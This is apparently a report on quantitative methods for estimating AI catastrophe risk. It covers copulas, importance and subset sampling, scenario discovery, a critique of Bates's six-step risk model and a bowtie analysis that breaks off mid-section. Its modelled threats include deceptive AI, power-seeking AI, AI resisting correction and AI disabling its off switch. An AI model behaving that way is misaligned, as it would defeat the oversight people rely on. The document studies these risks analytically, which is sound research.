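In a Bayesian network, the analyst draws an arrow from each condition to the conditions it directly affects. Experts then give a probability for each condition under every combination of its direct causes. They don't have to estimate anything for pairs of conditions with no arrow between them, which can save a great deal of work. The race factor and the six conditions it affects form a small network. It needs 13 probabilities, one for the factor and two for each condition (with and without the factor).

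A network also shows how evidence about one condition changes the probabilities of the others. In the example, learning that an arms race has begun raises the probability of a race future from 25% to 50%, which raises that of a fast takeoff from 24% to 32%, even though neither the arms race nor the fast takeoff causes the other. Jackson and colleagues see this kind of updating as one of the main attractions of using networks for AI risk, since new test results and incidents keep arriving.

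The number of probabilities a condition needs grows quickly with its number of causes. A yes-or-no condition with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't show an arms race speeding up AI progress while that progress intensifies the arms race. An analyst can represent such a loop by giving each year its own copy of the network, with arrows from one year to the next, but then there are many more arrows to justify.

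### Copulas

Networks are most convenient for conditions that either hold or don't. For continuous quantities, such as the size of a loss, analysts often use a copula, which describes how the percentiles of several quantities move together. The analyst keeps the input distribution for each quantity and chooses the copula separately.

With a Gaussian copula, the computer first draws a set of correlated values from bell curves. It converts each value to its percentile, then looks up that percentile in the corresponding input distribution. For example, if the first value is at the 97th percentile of its bell curve, the computer uses the 97th percentile of the first loss. The analyst has to supply a correlation for every pair of quantities.

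The Gaussian copula makes joint extremes rare. Suppose two losses have a copula correlation of 0.5. The table shows how often the second loss is extreme when the first one is. The t copula in the table has four degrees of freedom, a setting that controls how strongly extremes cluster.

| Copula | Both in their worst 1%, given that the first is | Both in their worst 0.1%, given that the first is |
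|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.1% |
| Gaussian | 13% | 5% |
| t | 29% | 26% |

Further into the tail, the Gaussian figure falls towards zero, while the t figure levels off at about 25%. Statisticians call this limit tail dependence. The t copula has it because the computer divides all the bell-curve values in a run by the same random number. When that number is small, all the values in the run move far from the middle together, much as a common crisis would make several risks extreme at once.

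*From Dependence to Causation* (2016) calls the Gaussian copula a poor choice for extreme events and notes that some people blamed it in part for the 2007 financial crisis. *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited* (2016) finds that the usual measures of tail dependence, which cover only cases where both quantities are equally extreme, don't miss any of the Gaussian copula's clustering of extremes. The paper encourages replacing it with copulas that have more tail dependence.

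Luo (2007), in *The t copula with Multiple Parameters of Degrees of Freedom*, notes that the t copula is commonly criticized for using one setting, the degrees of freedom, to govern the clustering of all the quantities, and proposes a version with a separate setting for each. That version has more numbers to estimate, and asking AI experts for degrees of freedom seems impractical.

It can be hard to tell which copula is right, even with plenty of data. In *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, Malevergne and Sornette found that most pairs of currencies and major stocks were compatible with a Gaussian copula. But the data were also compatible with a t copula with enough degrees of freedom, and for highly correlated assets the Gaussian copula could miss up to three in five joint extremes. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so an analyst should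 run the simulation with both copulas and treat the difference between the results as part of the uncertainty.

### A simulated supply chain

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, a February 2025 paper by Elija Perrier, applies a copula to AI. Perrier simulated an invented business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. The simulation compares the business without AI, with AI only in the warehouse, and with AI in all three stages.

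Since there are few records of AI failures, Perrier uses "lookalike" distributions borrowed from similar technology. One kind adds a small chance of an extreme failure, as in the previous section's warehouse robot example. Another starts with the old system's distribution and refits it as data about the AI system arrive. In an appendix, Perrier suggests using data invented by a language model in the meantime, though these would only reflect what the model has learned about such systems and wouldn't be evidence of how this one fails.

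In the simulation, picking takes 10 units of time on average without AI and usually about 8 with it, but AI picking has a 2% chance of a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution. A Gaussian copula links forecast errors to slow picking and, more weakly, slow picking to slow delivery. A second version replaces the copula with a Markov chain of working and failed states. The results are in arbitrary units of cost or time:

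| Dependence model | Use of AI | Mean | Value at risk (95%) | Expected shortfall (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| | Warehouse only | 10.9 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| | All stages | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| | Warehouse only | 40.4 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| | All stages | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

In the copula version, using AI everywhere improves the 95th percentile (value at risk) but worsens the average beyond it (expected shortfall). An analyst who looked only at value at risk would therefore recommend it. In the Markov version, AI makes every figure worse, including the mean, even though the paper concludes that AI typically lowers the mean. The two versions also give opposite results for using AI only in the warehouse, which reduces expected shortfall by 11% in the copula version and increases it by 28% in the Markov version.

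The two versions differ in how they assign costs as well as in how they model dependence, so the choice of dependence model may not be what reversed the answer. Perrier didn't run either version with independent stages, so the results can't show how much the dependence contributed. The paper also doesn't state the correlations or the number of runs.

Some of the inputs don't work as Perrier intended. The AI forecaster's rare "extreme" error averages only 3.7 percentage points, while its ordinary error is about 8 points in either direction. Perrier also appears to add the forecast error to the picking and delivery times to get the total, so an error in one direction cancels out a delay. Perrier presents the simulation as hypothetical, and it works as a demonstration of the steps, but it isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is in supply chains.

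### Correlations between ratings

An analyst who needs correlations for a copula might turn to the 2022 survey, for which Kilian and colleagues report correlations of 0.994 between the dominant risk and the technical risk, 0.993 between race dynamics and the developer, and 0.991 between race dynamics and safety techniques. Correlations this high would be extraordinary if they described the world. With a correlation of 0.99 between every pair of the six bad conditions, a Gaussian copula would put their joint probability at about 0.22, or 400 times what it would be if the conditions were independent.

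But these are correlations between ratings. In a survey, half the respondents might be pessimists who give both a fast takeoff and an arms race a 90% chance, and the other half optimists who give both 10%. The ratings of the two conditions would then have a correlation of 1, even if every respondent believed that neither condition affects the other. If all respondents instead gave both conditions a 50% chance and believed that they always coincide, the dependence would be perfect, but there would be no correlation to measure because everyone gave the same answers.

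Kilian and colleagues also averaged the conditions within each dimension before they calculated these figures, so the score for race dynamics combines cooperation with an arms race. A high correlation between race dynamics and the developer can't show whether an arms race goes with a national programme, a company or a coalition, and a simulation would need that information. They had told respondents to judge each condition independently, so they collected no judgements about which conditions go together.

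Correlations between respondents are still useful for representing disagreement, and drawing one expert per run preserves them. The simulation then has to add dependence between the conditions within each expert's runs, based on answers to questions about that dependence.

### The cost of dependence and the case for smaller models

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs. Five inputs have 10 pairs, ten have 45, and the 14 dimensions of the 2022 survey have 91. The next table shows how many numbers experts would have to supply if every dimension had only two conditions.

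| Method | 6 dimensions | 14 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 6 | 14 |
| Bayesian network with one common cause | 13 | 29 |
| Gaussian copula | 21 | 105 |
| Cross-impact matrix | 36 | 196 |
| All conditional probabilities | 63 | 16,383 |

In a September 2026 workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues write that most current models of AI risk assume conditions are independent, which they call "rarely justified". They give the example of an AI system that is good at writing malware, which is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Such dependence can change the result for the three-step cyberattack in the previous section, where success rates of 40%, 25% and 20% gave an overall rate of 2%. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be strong, which multiplies each rate by 1.5, or weak, which halves each rate. The average rate for each step stays the same, but the attack now succeeds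 3.5% of the time.

Jackson and colleagues see the difficulty of modelling dependence as a strong practical reason to use fewer parameters. They warn that extra parameters can be so uncertain that adding them defeats its purpose. Participants in their workshop also doubted that very detailed models are worthwhile when the data are poor, since detail can give a false sense of accuracy.

The race factor example supports their warning. If the factor is present in a quarter of futures and multiplies each probability by 1.5, the six conditions coincide in 1 future in 590. If it is present in a tenth of futures and triples each probability, they coincide in 1 in 25. Both versions keep the same six separate probabilities as before, and few experts could say confidently which is closer to the truth.

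A smaller model doesn't get rid of dependence, though. Someone who directly estimates an attack's overall chance of success still has to judge how its steps depend on one another, but doesn't write that judgment down. This can work well if there are records of whole attacks for comparison. It works less well for a combination of conditions that has never occurred, and removing conditions from the model also removes some of the combinations the analyst wanted to explore.

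A reasonable compromise is to keep the conditions and link them through one or two common causes, which requires far fewer estimates than linking every pair directly. The analyst can then vary the strength of each cause and report how the answer changes. The comparison should include independence, where the strength is zero, but there is little reason to assume it by default for conditions as closely connected as an arms race and weak international governance.

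## Finding the rare, severe cases

The most harmful combinations of conditions may be rare, whether or not the analyst links the conditions through a common cause. A simulation of ordinary size may contain only a few of them, or none. The analyst then needs to know how far to trust the estimate, how to generate more of the severe runs, and how to turn those runs into a scenario people can plan for.

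### What counts as rare

Almost every exact combination in the six-dimension running example is rare, even a harmless one. The probability of a region of outcomes, such as all runs in which harm exceeds a threshold, is therefore more useful. Under the threshold rule, harm jumps to 1,000 units when at least five of the six bad conditions hold, which is true of 15 of the 1,296 combinations. Those 15 have a combined probability of 1 in 113, whereas the worst combination alone has a probability of 1 in 1,800. Looking only at the worst combination would understate the chance of reaching 1,000 units by a factor of 16.

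### How many runs are enough

Suppose a region has probability *p*. In *N* independent runs, the number of hits (runs that land in the region) has a variance of *Np*(1 − *p*). The analyst estimates *p* by dividing the hits by *N*, so the estimate has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). Dividing this by *p* gives the relative error:

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

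When *p* is small, the relative error is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of hits. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 hits, or 100/*p* runs.

| Event | Probability | Runs needed for 10% error | Error with 10,000 runs | Chance that 1,000 runs miss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four or more bad conditions | 6.1% | 1,500 | 4% | Practically zero |
| Five or more | 0.89% | 11,000 | 11% | 0.01% |
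| All six | 0.055% | 180,000 | 43% | 58% |

In about 95% of simulations with 10,000 runs each, all six conditions occur together between two and ten times, which gives an estimated probability between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 1,000.

If there are no hits at all, the estimate is zero, which is misleading. The "rule of three" gives a better answer. The analyst looks for the largest *p* that would still produce no hits 5% of the time:

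$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If 1,000 runs produce no severe case, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that the probability of one is below 0.3%. The true probability in this example is 0.055%, so this limit is correct but not very informative. It accounts only for random sampling error, so it is meaningless if the input probabilities are wrong.

With a simple table of ratings, 180,000 runs take seconds, but at a minute per run they take 125 days on one processor. A good reason to do so many is that five severe runs are too few to show a pattern. A more precise probability alone would not justify that much computing time, because modest errors in the six inputs already move the estimate between 1 in 160 and 1 in 20,700.

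### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes the rare event common on purpose, then corrects for having done so. The computer draws each run *x* from a new distribution *Q* instead of the original *P*, and gives the run a weight of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*). The estimate is:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}_A(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

The term **1**<sub>*A*</sub>(*x*) is 1 if the run is severe and 0 otherwise. A severe run that *Q* makes ten times as likely counts as one tenth of a severe run.

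Suppose the analyst raises each of the six bad conditions to 50% and shrinks the other conditions in each dimension in proportion. All six now hold in 1 run in 64, so 10,000 runs contain about 156 hits instead of five or six. Each hit has the same weight:

$$\frac{0.00055}{1/64} \approx 0.035, \qquad \hat p \approx \frac{156 \times 0.035}{10{,}000} \approx 0.00055$$

The relative error falls from 43% to 8%. Ordinary sampling would need about 290,000 runs to do as well.

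According to *State-independent Importance Sampling for Random Walks with Regularly Varying Increments* (2012), the ideal is to sample only futures in which the rare event happens, keeping their original relative probabilities. Every run would then include the event and have the same weight, so the estimate would have no error. But that weight is the probability the analyst is trying to estimate, so she would already need to know the answer. In practice, she guesses which conditions lead to disaster and makes those more likely in the simulation.

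A bad guess can be worse than no guess. Suppose the same disaster can also happen when a slow transition, monopolization and strong international governance coincide. In this invented case, one company gradually takes over the economy and then the powerful international body meant to regulate it. With the rescaled 2022 probabilities, this slow route has a 1.6% chance. Adding the fast route, in which all six bad conditions hold, brings the total to 1.7%.

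An analyst who has thought only of the fast route might raise the probability of each of the six bad conditions to 90%. Her error for the fast route then drops below 1%. But *Q* makes a slow transition, monopolization and strong governance very unlikely, and in 63% of simulations none of the 10,000 runs takes the slow route. In those simulations she reports a probability of 0.055% with a tiny margin of error, but the true probability is 30 times higher. If one run takes the slow route, its large weight at least triples the estimate. Ordinary sampling would have found about 162 slow-route disasters and estimated the total to within about 8%.

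Researchers have known about this problem since 1997, when Glasserman and Wang gave examples in which seemingly optimal importance sampling did much worse than ordinary Monte Carlo, as *Efficient importance sampling for Monte Carlo evaluation of exceedance probabilities* (2007) recounts. *Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* (2020) concludes that making a rare event typical isn't enough. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) describes a test in which an event could happen in four equally likely ways and the sampler targeted only one. The estimate settled at a quarter of the true value, again with a small reported error.

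The usual remedy is to mix several sampling distributions, one aimed at each route. The analyst could aim half the runs at the fast route and half at the slow one, and calculate each weight from the average of the two distributions. This helps only with routes she knows about, so to guard against others she can also draw a tenth of the runs from the original distribution. With 10,000 runs, the 1,000 drawn this way would include about 16 slow-route disasters even if she had never thought of that route. Including them in the mix also keeps every weight at or below 10, so a single run could no longer dominate the estimate.

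### Subset simulation

Subset simulation approaches the rare event in stages, so the analyst doesn't have to guess in advance which conditions cause it. She needs only a score for how close a run is to disaster. She sets a series of increasingly severe levels *F*₁, *F*₂, …, *F*ₘ, each contained in the one before, and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each level to the next:

$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\times P(F_2\mid F_1)\times \dots \times P(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

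In the six-condition example, the score could be the number of bad conditions:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least three bad conditions | 23.4% |
| At least four, given at least three | 26.1% |
| At least five, given at least four | 14.5% |
| All six, given at least five | 6.2% |

The four probabilities multiply to 0.055%, but none of them is hard to estimate. The computer begins with 1,000 ordinary runs, of which about 234 have at least three bad conditions. It copies these and makes small random changes to the copies, for example by redrawing one dimension from its original probabilities. It keeps a change if the run still has at least three bad conditions, and otherwise undoes it. Once it has 1,000 such runs, it picks out those with at least four bad conditions and repeats the process.

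Four rounds of 1,000 runs produce about 62 runs with all six conditions, compared with about two in 4,000 ordinary runs. This reduces the relative error from 67% to 16% at best. The real error is somewhat larger because each run resembles the one it came from.

Engineers use subset simulation to estimate how often structures fail. They usually set the levels so that every step has the same probability, according to *Imprecise Subset Simulation* (2021). In 100 runs on a problem with a known answer, reported in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015), the method was fairly accurate and far better than ordinary Monte Carlo for rare events.

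When there are several ways to fail, subset simulation can also miss some of them. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) warn in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that the runs can get trapped in one region. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) attributes this to regions that look unimportant at the early levels but become important at the later ones, when no runs are left near them.

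Suppose the slow route needs several more conditions, so its chance is only 1 in 2,000, and it does little harm until the last one holds. The first 1,000 runs miss it about 61% of the time. When they do, later rounds could reach it only through futures that score too low to keep, so the remaining rounds explore only the fast route and the final estimate is about half the true probability.

Repeating the whole procedure is a useful check, because some repetitions will find the slow route by luck and give a noticeably higher answer. Ten repetitions would all miss it less than 1% of the time, but only because their first rounds add up to 10,000 ordinary runs. They would almost certainly all miss a route with a chance of 1 in a million. Kanjilal and Bect propose choosing the levels so that runs survive in several directions, which makes the method less likely to drop a route it has already found.

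### What the severe runs have in common

Once the analyst has enough severe runs, she can compare how often each condition occurs in them and in all runs. Under the threshold rule, with harm of 1,000 units counting as severe, the comparison looks like this:

| Condition | All runs | Severe runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 24% | 80% | 3.4 |
| Centralised diffusion | 25% | 81% | 3.3 |
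| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 28% | 84% | 3.0 |
| Arms race | 31% | 86% | 2.8 |
| Weak international governance | 32% | 87% | 2.7 |
| Influence-seeking AI | 33% | 88% | 2.6 |
| Advanced AI appears first in the US or EU | 49% | 49% | 1.0 |

The table correctly shows that the region makes no difference, since the threshold rule doesn't use it. The rule treats the other six conditions alike, so ranking them would be a mistake. Influence-seeking AI is the most frequent condition in severe runs and fast takeoff has the highest ratio, but these differences come entirely from how common each condition was to begin with.

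Frequencies can be misleading when there are several routes to disaster. If the 1.6% slow route is possible and "severe" means a disaster by either route, about 97% of severe runs have a slow transition. A fast takeoff appears in only 3% of them, compared with 24% of all runs. A fast takeoff is essential to the fast route, but someone reading the table might conclude that it protects against disaster.

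Clustering the severe runs can separate the routes. The distance between two runs can be measured simply by counting the dimensions in which their conditions differ. The computer groups runs that are close together, and the analyst can describe each group by its most typical run. Because that run is a real combination of conditions, this avoids the averaging that blurred the extremes in the 2022 study by Kilian and colleagues. But with 10,000 ordinary runs, the fast route would produce only five or six of the roughly 167 disasters, and a clustering program could easily put them in another group. Importance sampling aimed at both routes would provide enough runs of each kind.

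Clusters still don't show what distinguishes severe runs from harmless ones. For example, advanced AI might appear first in the US or EU in about half the runs in a severe cluster, but also in about half of the harmless runs.

### Scenario discovery

Scenario discovery looks for conditions that are common in severe model runs and uncommon in other runs. Researchers at RAND developed it in the early 2000s as an alternative to writing scenarios first and then working out their consequences (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026, *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*). The analyst runs a model many times, marks the runs with outcomes of interest, and has an algorithm search for a short rule that describes them. A scenario in this sense is a set of circumstances in which a proposed policy performs poorly (Bryant, 2009, *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification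 and Data-Mining Algorithms*).

The rule usually takes the form of a "box", a set of limits on some of the inputs, such as "fast takeoff, arms race and any level of governance below strong". Two measures show how good a box is:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{severe runs in the box}}{\text{all severe runs}}, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{\text{severe runs in the box}}{\text{all runs in the box}}$$

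A box with low coverage leaves out many of the disasters, and one with low density includes many futures that turn out fine. Raising one usually lowers the other. In 10,000 runs of the six-condition example, about 89 are severe under the threshold rule. Adding one condition at a time to the box gives:

| Conditions in the box | Runs in the box | Severe runs in the box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
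| Fast takeoff | 2,390 | 71 | 80% | 3% |
| and arms race | 741 | 59 | 66% | 8% |
| and weak governance | 240 | 47 | 54% | 20% |
| and influence-seeking AI | 80 | 36 | 41% | 46% |
| and advanced AI in under 20 years | 22 | 22 | 25% | 100% |

Simplicity is a third aim. A policymaker can plan around three conditions more easily than around five, so the three-condition box may be the most useful even though only one in five of its runs is severe.

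The most widely used algorithm for finding boxes is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999 and RAND researchers later adapted. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, describe its steps:

1. Start with a box that contains every run.
2. List every thin slice that could come off. For a quantity, this means a small share of the runs at the top or bottom of its range. For a dimension with separate conditions, it means all runs with one of those conditions.
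3. Remove the slice that most improves the density of what is left.
4. Repeat, keeping a record of every box along the way.

PRIM then tries adding small slices back, in case it removed too much. The analyst looks through the recorded boxes and chooses one. The method is "patient" because each cut is small, so an early mistake has a limited effect.

When a dimension has only three or four conditions, as in the AI tables, removing one can take out a third of the runs. The simple version of step 3 tends to make such large cuts because they raise density quickly. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested versions that also account for how many runs each cut removes. On 20,000 runs of a model of the European energy system, with 46 uncertain inputs of mixed types, these versions produced boxes with better coverage and density. An analyst applying PRIM to a table of AI conditions should probably use one of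 them.

### An application with real numbers

In 2010, Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert demonstrated scenario discovery on a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know under what conditions the policy would become unacceptably expensive. The model had nine uncertain inputs, including the cost of producing biofuel, the supply of cheap biomass and how much drivers cut back when prices rise. They ran it 882 times with Latin hypercube sampling, and costs were unacceptably high in 89 runs, about 10%.

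EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a software tutorial, repeats the analysis on the original data with slightly different software. Peeling until every run in the box was too expensive left six restrictions and a coverage of only 51%. An earlier box had four restrictions, 75% coverage and 77% density. One of the four, on the cost of making fuel from plant fibre, could easily have been due to chance, and dropping it left this scenario:

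| Input | Range explored | Range in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of cheap biomass (million tons) | 450 to about 1,000 | Below 756 |
| Price of further biomass (dollars per ton) | 90 to 200 | Above 150 |
| Fall in transport fuel demand when the price rises 10% | 2% to 8% | Below about 4.2% |

The policy becomes too expensive when cheap biomass is limited, additional biomass is costly, and drivers don't cut back much. Of the 95 runs in the box, 68 are too expensive (a density of 72%), and they make up 76% of all the runs that are too expensive (the coverage). The box uses only three of the nine inputs. A government could watch those three, or add a clause that relaxes the target if biomass prices rise.

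The tutorial also reruns PRIM on ten random samples of the data. The three inputs in the final box appeared in all ten results. The restriction on plant-fibre fuel appeared in nine, even though it failed the test for chance, so the two checks can disagree. PRIM found no acceptable second box for the remaining 21 expensive runs, so the scenario leaves about a quarter of the failures unexplained.

A density of 72% doesn't mean the policy has a 72% chance of failing in those circumstances, because the runs covered the ranges of the inputs without regard to how likely each value was. In the six-condition example, the computer drew conditions according to their probabilities, so a density of 20% does mean a 20% chance of severe harm inside the box, if the inputs and the rule are right. If the runs come from importance sampling, the analyst has to add up the runs' weights instead of counting the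 runs, or both measures will be wrong.

### Disasters that don't fit in a box

Even with perfect data, PRIM can't describe the threshold rule in one box. "Any five of these six conditions" is a short, clear description of every severe run, but a box can only list specific conditions. Covering all the severe runs at full density takes six boxes, each leaving out a different condition. ter Horst and colleagues cite advice to use no more than three or four scenarios, each based on two or three uncertainties, and six boxes of five conditions are well over both limits.

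PRIM can also merge separate regions into one box, especially when there are several routes to disaster. A box around both the fast and slow routes would allow either kind of transition with either an arms race or monopolization, so it would include a slow transition with an arms race, which belongs to neither route. Clustering the severe runs first and then applying PRIM to each cluster reduces this problem.

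Another common algorithm, Classification and Regression Trees (CART), repeatedly splits the runs in two, so it can represent several regions. On the renewable energy data, it produced eight boxes, the best of which had 61% coverage and 64% density, both lower than PRIM's. Ter Horst and colleagues also tested a version of CART that can cut diagonally across several inputs at once. It did no better overall than the older algorithms, and its rules, such as "0.6 times growth minus 0.4 times fuel price", are harder to explain to a minister.

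### What it means to surface a scenario

Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen argue that scenario discovery can find surprising scenarios that planners miss, because planners narrow the uncertainties to a few big trends before they consider the outcomes, whereas the algorithm narrows them afterwards. That seems right, and useful for studying AI risk. Few planners would think to pair strong international governance with disaster. Respondents to the 2022 survey gave such governance an impact rating of only 0.15, among the most benign in the table.

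But a simulation would find the slow route only because somebody had written into the impact rule that a monopolist could take over a powerful regulator. It reveals a consequence that nobody had worked out from the listed conditions and the chosen rule. This can be valuable when there are millions of combinations.

A box is also less than a scenario as Touzet and colleagues use the term, because it lacks the causal steps from a source of danger to the harm. PRIM shows that a fast takeoff, an arms race and weak governance often occur together in severe runs, but not which came first or what people could have done in between. Specialists have to supply that account, and trying to write it helps test the result. If they can't find a believable path from the conditions to the harm, the impact rule may be wrong. The analyst can also rerun the search with a different rule, such as multiplication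 instead of a threshold, and see whether the same conditions still stand out.

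## What published simulations of AI risk have found

Three simulations of AI risk, published between 2022 and 2026, model chains of events instead of tables of world conditions. They estimate the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, the chance that humans lose control of AI by 2070, and the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. All three multiply uncertain steps, and their results depend heavily on how the analysts drew those steps and summarised the runs.

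### A chain of six steps

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics, wrote *'Dissolving' AI Risk* in 2022 for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. The Future Fund put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 15% if someone invents AGI, and gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its direction. The main estimate from Bates's simulation was 1.6%.

The model comes from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, who broke an AI catastrophe before 2070 into six steps that must all happen. His probabilities for the steps multiplied to about 5%, which he later raised to about 10%. Bates dropped the 2070 deadline, assumed that someone invents AGI, and surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert.

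| Step, given that the earlier ones happen | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity for good | 57.0% | 75.9% |
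| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Average answer when asked for the overall risk directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

In each of 5,000 runs, the computer picked a random respondent's answer to each of the six questions and multiplied the answers. A run might therefore combine one person's view of how hard alignment is with another's view of whether humans could contain an AGI.

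Bates took this method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe seems likely to contain many civilisations but shows no sign of any. The usual way to estimate their number is the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as how many planets could support life. Sandberg and his co-authors repeatedly picked a published estimate for each factor at random and looked at the whole distribution of results.

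In about 51% of Bates's runs, the risk of catastrophe was below 3%, so the median is just under 3%. In about 5% of runs, it was 50% or more. The 1.6% is the geometric mean, the 5,000th root of the product of all the results. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, and that the actual risk is almost ten times lower than most experts think.

### The mean and the median of a product

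A smaller example shows where the gap between 18.7% and 1.6% comes from. Suppose that for each of six steps, half the experts say 20% and the other half say 90%, and each run picks an answer to each step independently. The average answer is 55%, and the mean of the product is:

$$E[p_1 p_2 \cdots p_6] = E[p_1]\,E[p_2]\cdots E[p_6] = 0.55^6 \approx 2.8\%$$

This holds for any independent draws, however widely the experts disagree. But the median run has three high answers and three low ones, which gives a risk of 0.9³ × 0.2³, or 0.58%. The mean is almost five times higher because of a few dangerous runs. All six answers are high in 1 run out of 64, and the risk in that run is 53%. Runs with at least five high answers make up 11% of all runs and contribute 70% of the mean.

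The geometric mean is also 0.58% in this example. In general, it is:

$$\exp\left(E[\ln p_1] + E[\ln p_2] + \dots + E[\ln p_6]\right)$$

Logarithms fall steeply as a probability approaches zero, so a low answer lowers the geometric mean more than an equally distant high answer raises it. The geometric mean is therefore always below the arithmetic mean unless everyone gives the same answer. An analyst can calculate both means from the answers to each question without a simulation. Random draws are useful for estimating the rest of the distribution, such as the share of runs below 3%.

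By the same equation, the mean of Bates's runs should be close to 18.7%, but Bates describes it as "perhaps around 15%". Bates converted the answers to odds and may have averaged them in that form, which could explain the difference. For the 20% and 90% above, this would give an average of 60% instead of 55%. Either way, the mean is about ten times the headline figure.

Bates's estimate fell from 18.7% without uncertainty to 1.6% with it because Bates switched from the mean to the geometric mean. Bates attributes the drop to including uncertainty, but uncertainty about independent steps doesn't change the mean.

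### Does a low median mean a low risk?

The Fermi paradox concerns how surprising it is to see no aliens, so the chance that there are none matters more than their average number. Bates quotes an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and creates 10 billion civilisations on heads and none on tails. The mean is 5 billion, but an empty universe is no surprise because it happens half the time.

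The mean is more useful if the coin determines a risk instead. If heads makes a catastrophe 40% likely and tails makes it impossible, the overall probability of a catastrophe is 20%. The mean gives this probability, but the geometric mean is zero.

The same reasoning applies to Bates's runs. If each run ended with a random draw to decide whether the catastrophe happened, a mean risk of 15% would produce about 750 catastrophes in 5,000 runs, and a risk of 1.6% would produce about 80.

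The geometric mean of probabilities also combines opinions inconsistently. If one expert gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 99%, the geometric mean is about 10% both for a catastrophe and for no catastrophe. The geometric mean of odds, the alternative discussed earlier, gives 50% for each.

Bates concedes that people could dispute whether 1.6% is the right figure for a fair bet, and wants readers to look at the whole distribution instead. The distribution shows how valuable further research could be. In the coin example, suppose a catastrophe costs 100 units and a precaution that removes the risk costs 10. A government that doesn't know how the coin landed should pay for the precaution, because its expected loss is otherwise 20. If it can find out first, it pays only after heads, and its expected cost falls from 10 to 5. Bates's advice to spend more on finding out whether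 the risk is high or low is therefore sensible, and it doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure.

The independence of the draws is a more serious problem, and Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In the example with six steps, suppose that half the experts answer 90% every time and the other half always answer 20%. Drawing each answer independently gives a mean risk of 2.8%, but taking all six answers from the same person gives 27%. Bates's survey results may reflect this effect, since respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%, more than the product of the six averages. People may also be bad at multiplying six probabilities in their heads. Bates could have avoided mixing people's answers by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and plotting the 42 results.

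"Low risk" in this model refers only to the risk of an AGI getting out of control, so a future in which someone deliberately gives an AGI a catastrophic task counts as safe. With the average answers, about 27% of futures are classed as safe at that step. Bates acknowledges that an AI could still kill most people in such a future.

The model assumes that only one AGI is ever invented, or at least that only the most dangerous one matters. If containing one AGI doesn't guarantee containing the next, risk accumulates in a way the model leaves out. Ten systems with independent risks of 3% each would have a 26% chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

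Unnecessary steps can also make the result too low. Bates cites a critic of the Fermi-paradox paper who argues that the Drake equation shouldn't require planets, because life might arise elsewhere. Bates tested the AI model for this problem by merging some of its steps, leaving four. Fewer runs then had a very low risk, but the geometric mean barely changed.

Bates also ran the model with only the experts' answers, and with adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers. In those versions, 35% to 40% of runs had a risk below 3%, so the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world holds only for the full survey. In every version where the answers differed widely, the distribution was skewed, with a mean well above its median.

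### Loss of control as a bowtie

A preprint posted in June 2026 uses a bowtie diagram to estimate the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. A bowtie diagram has one undesired event in the middle. On the left, a fault tree shows the threats that could cause it, and on the right, an event tree shows what could follow. Barriers on both sides represent measures to prevent the event or limit its consequences.

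The researchers chose six threats: self-improving AI, power-seeking AI, deceptive AI, AI that resists correction, AI that disables its off switch, and malicious use by people. They gave each threat a starting probability and two or three barriers, then multiplied the starting probability by the chance that every barrier fails. For deceptive AI, the most likely values are:

$$0.20 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.45 = 2.7\%$$

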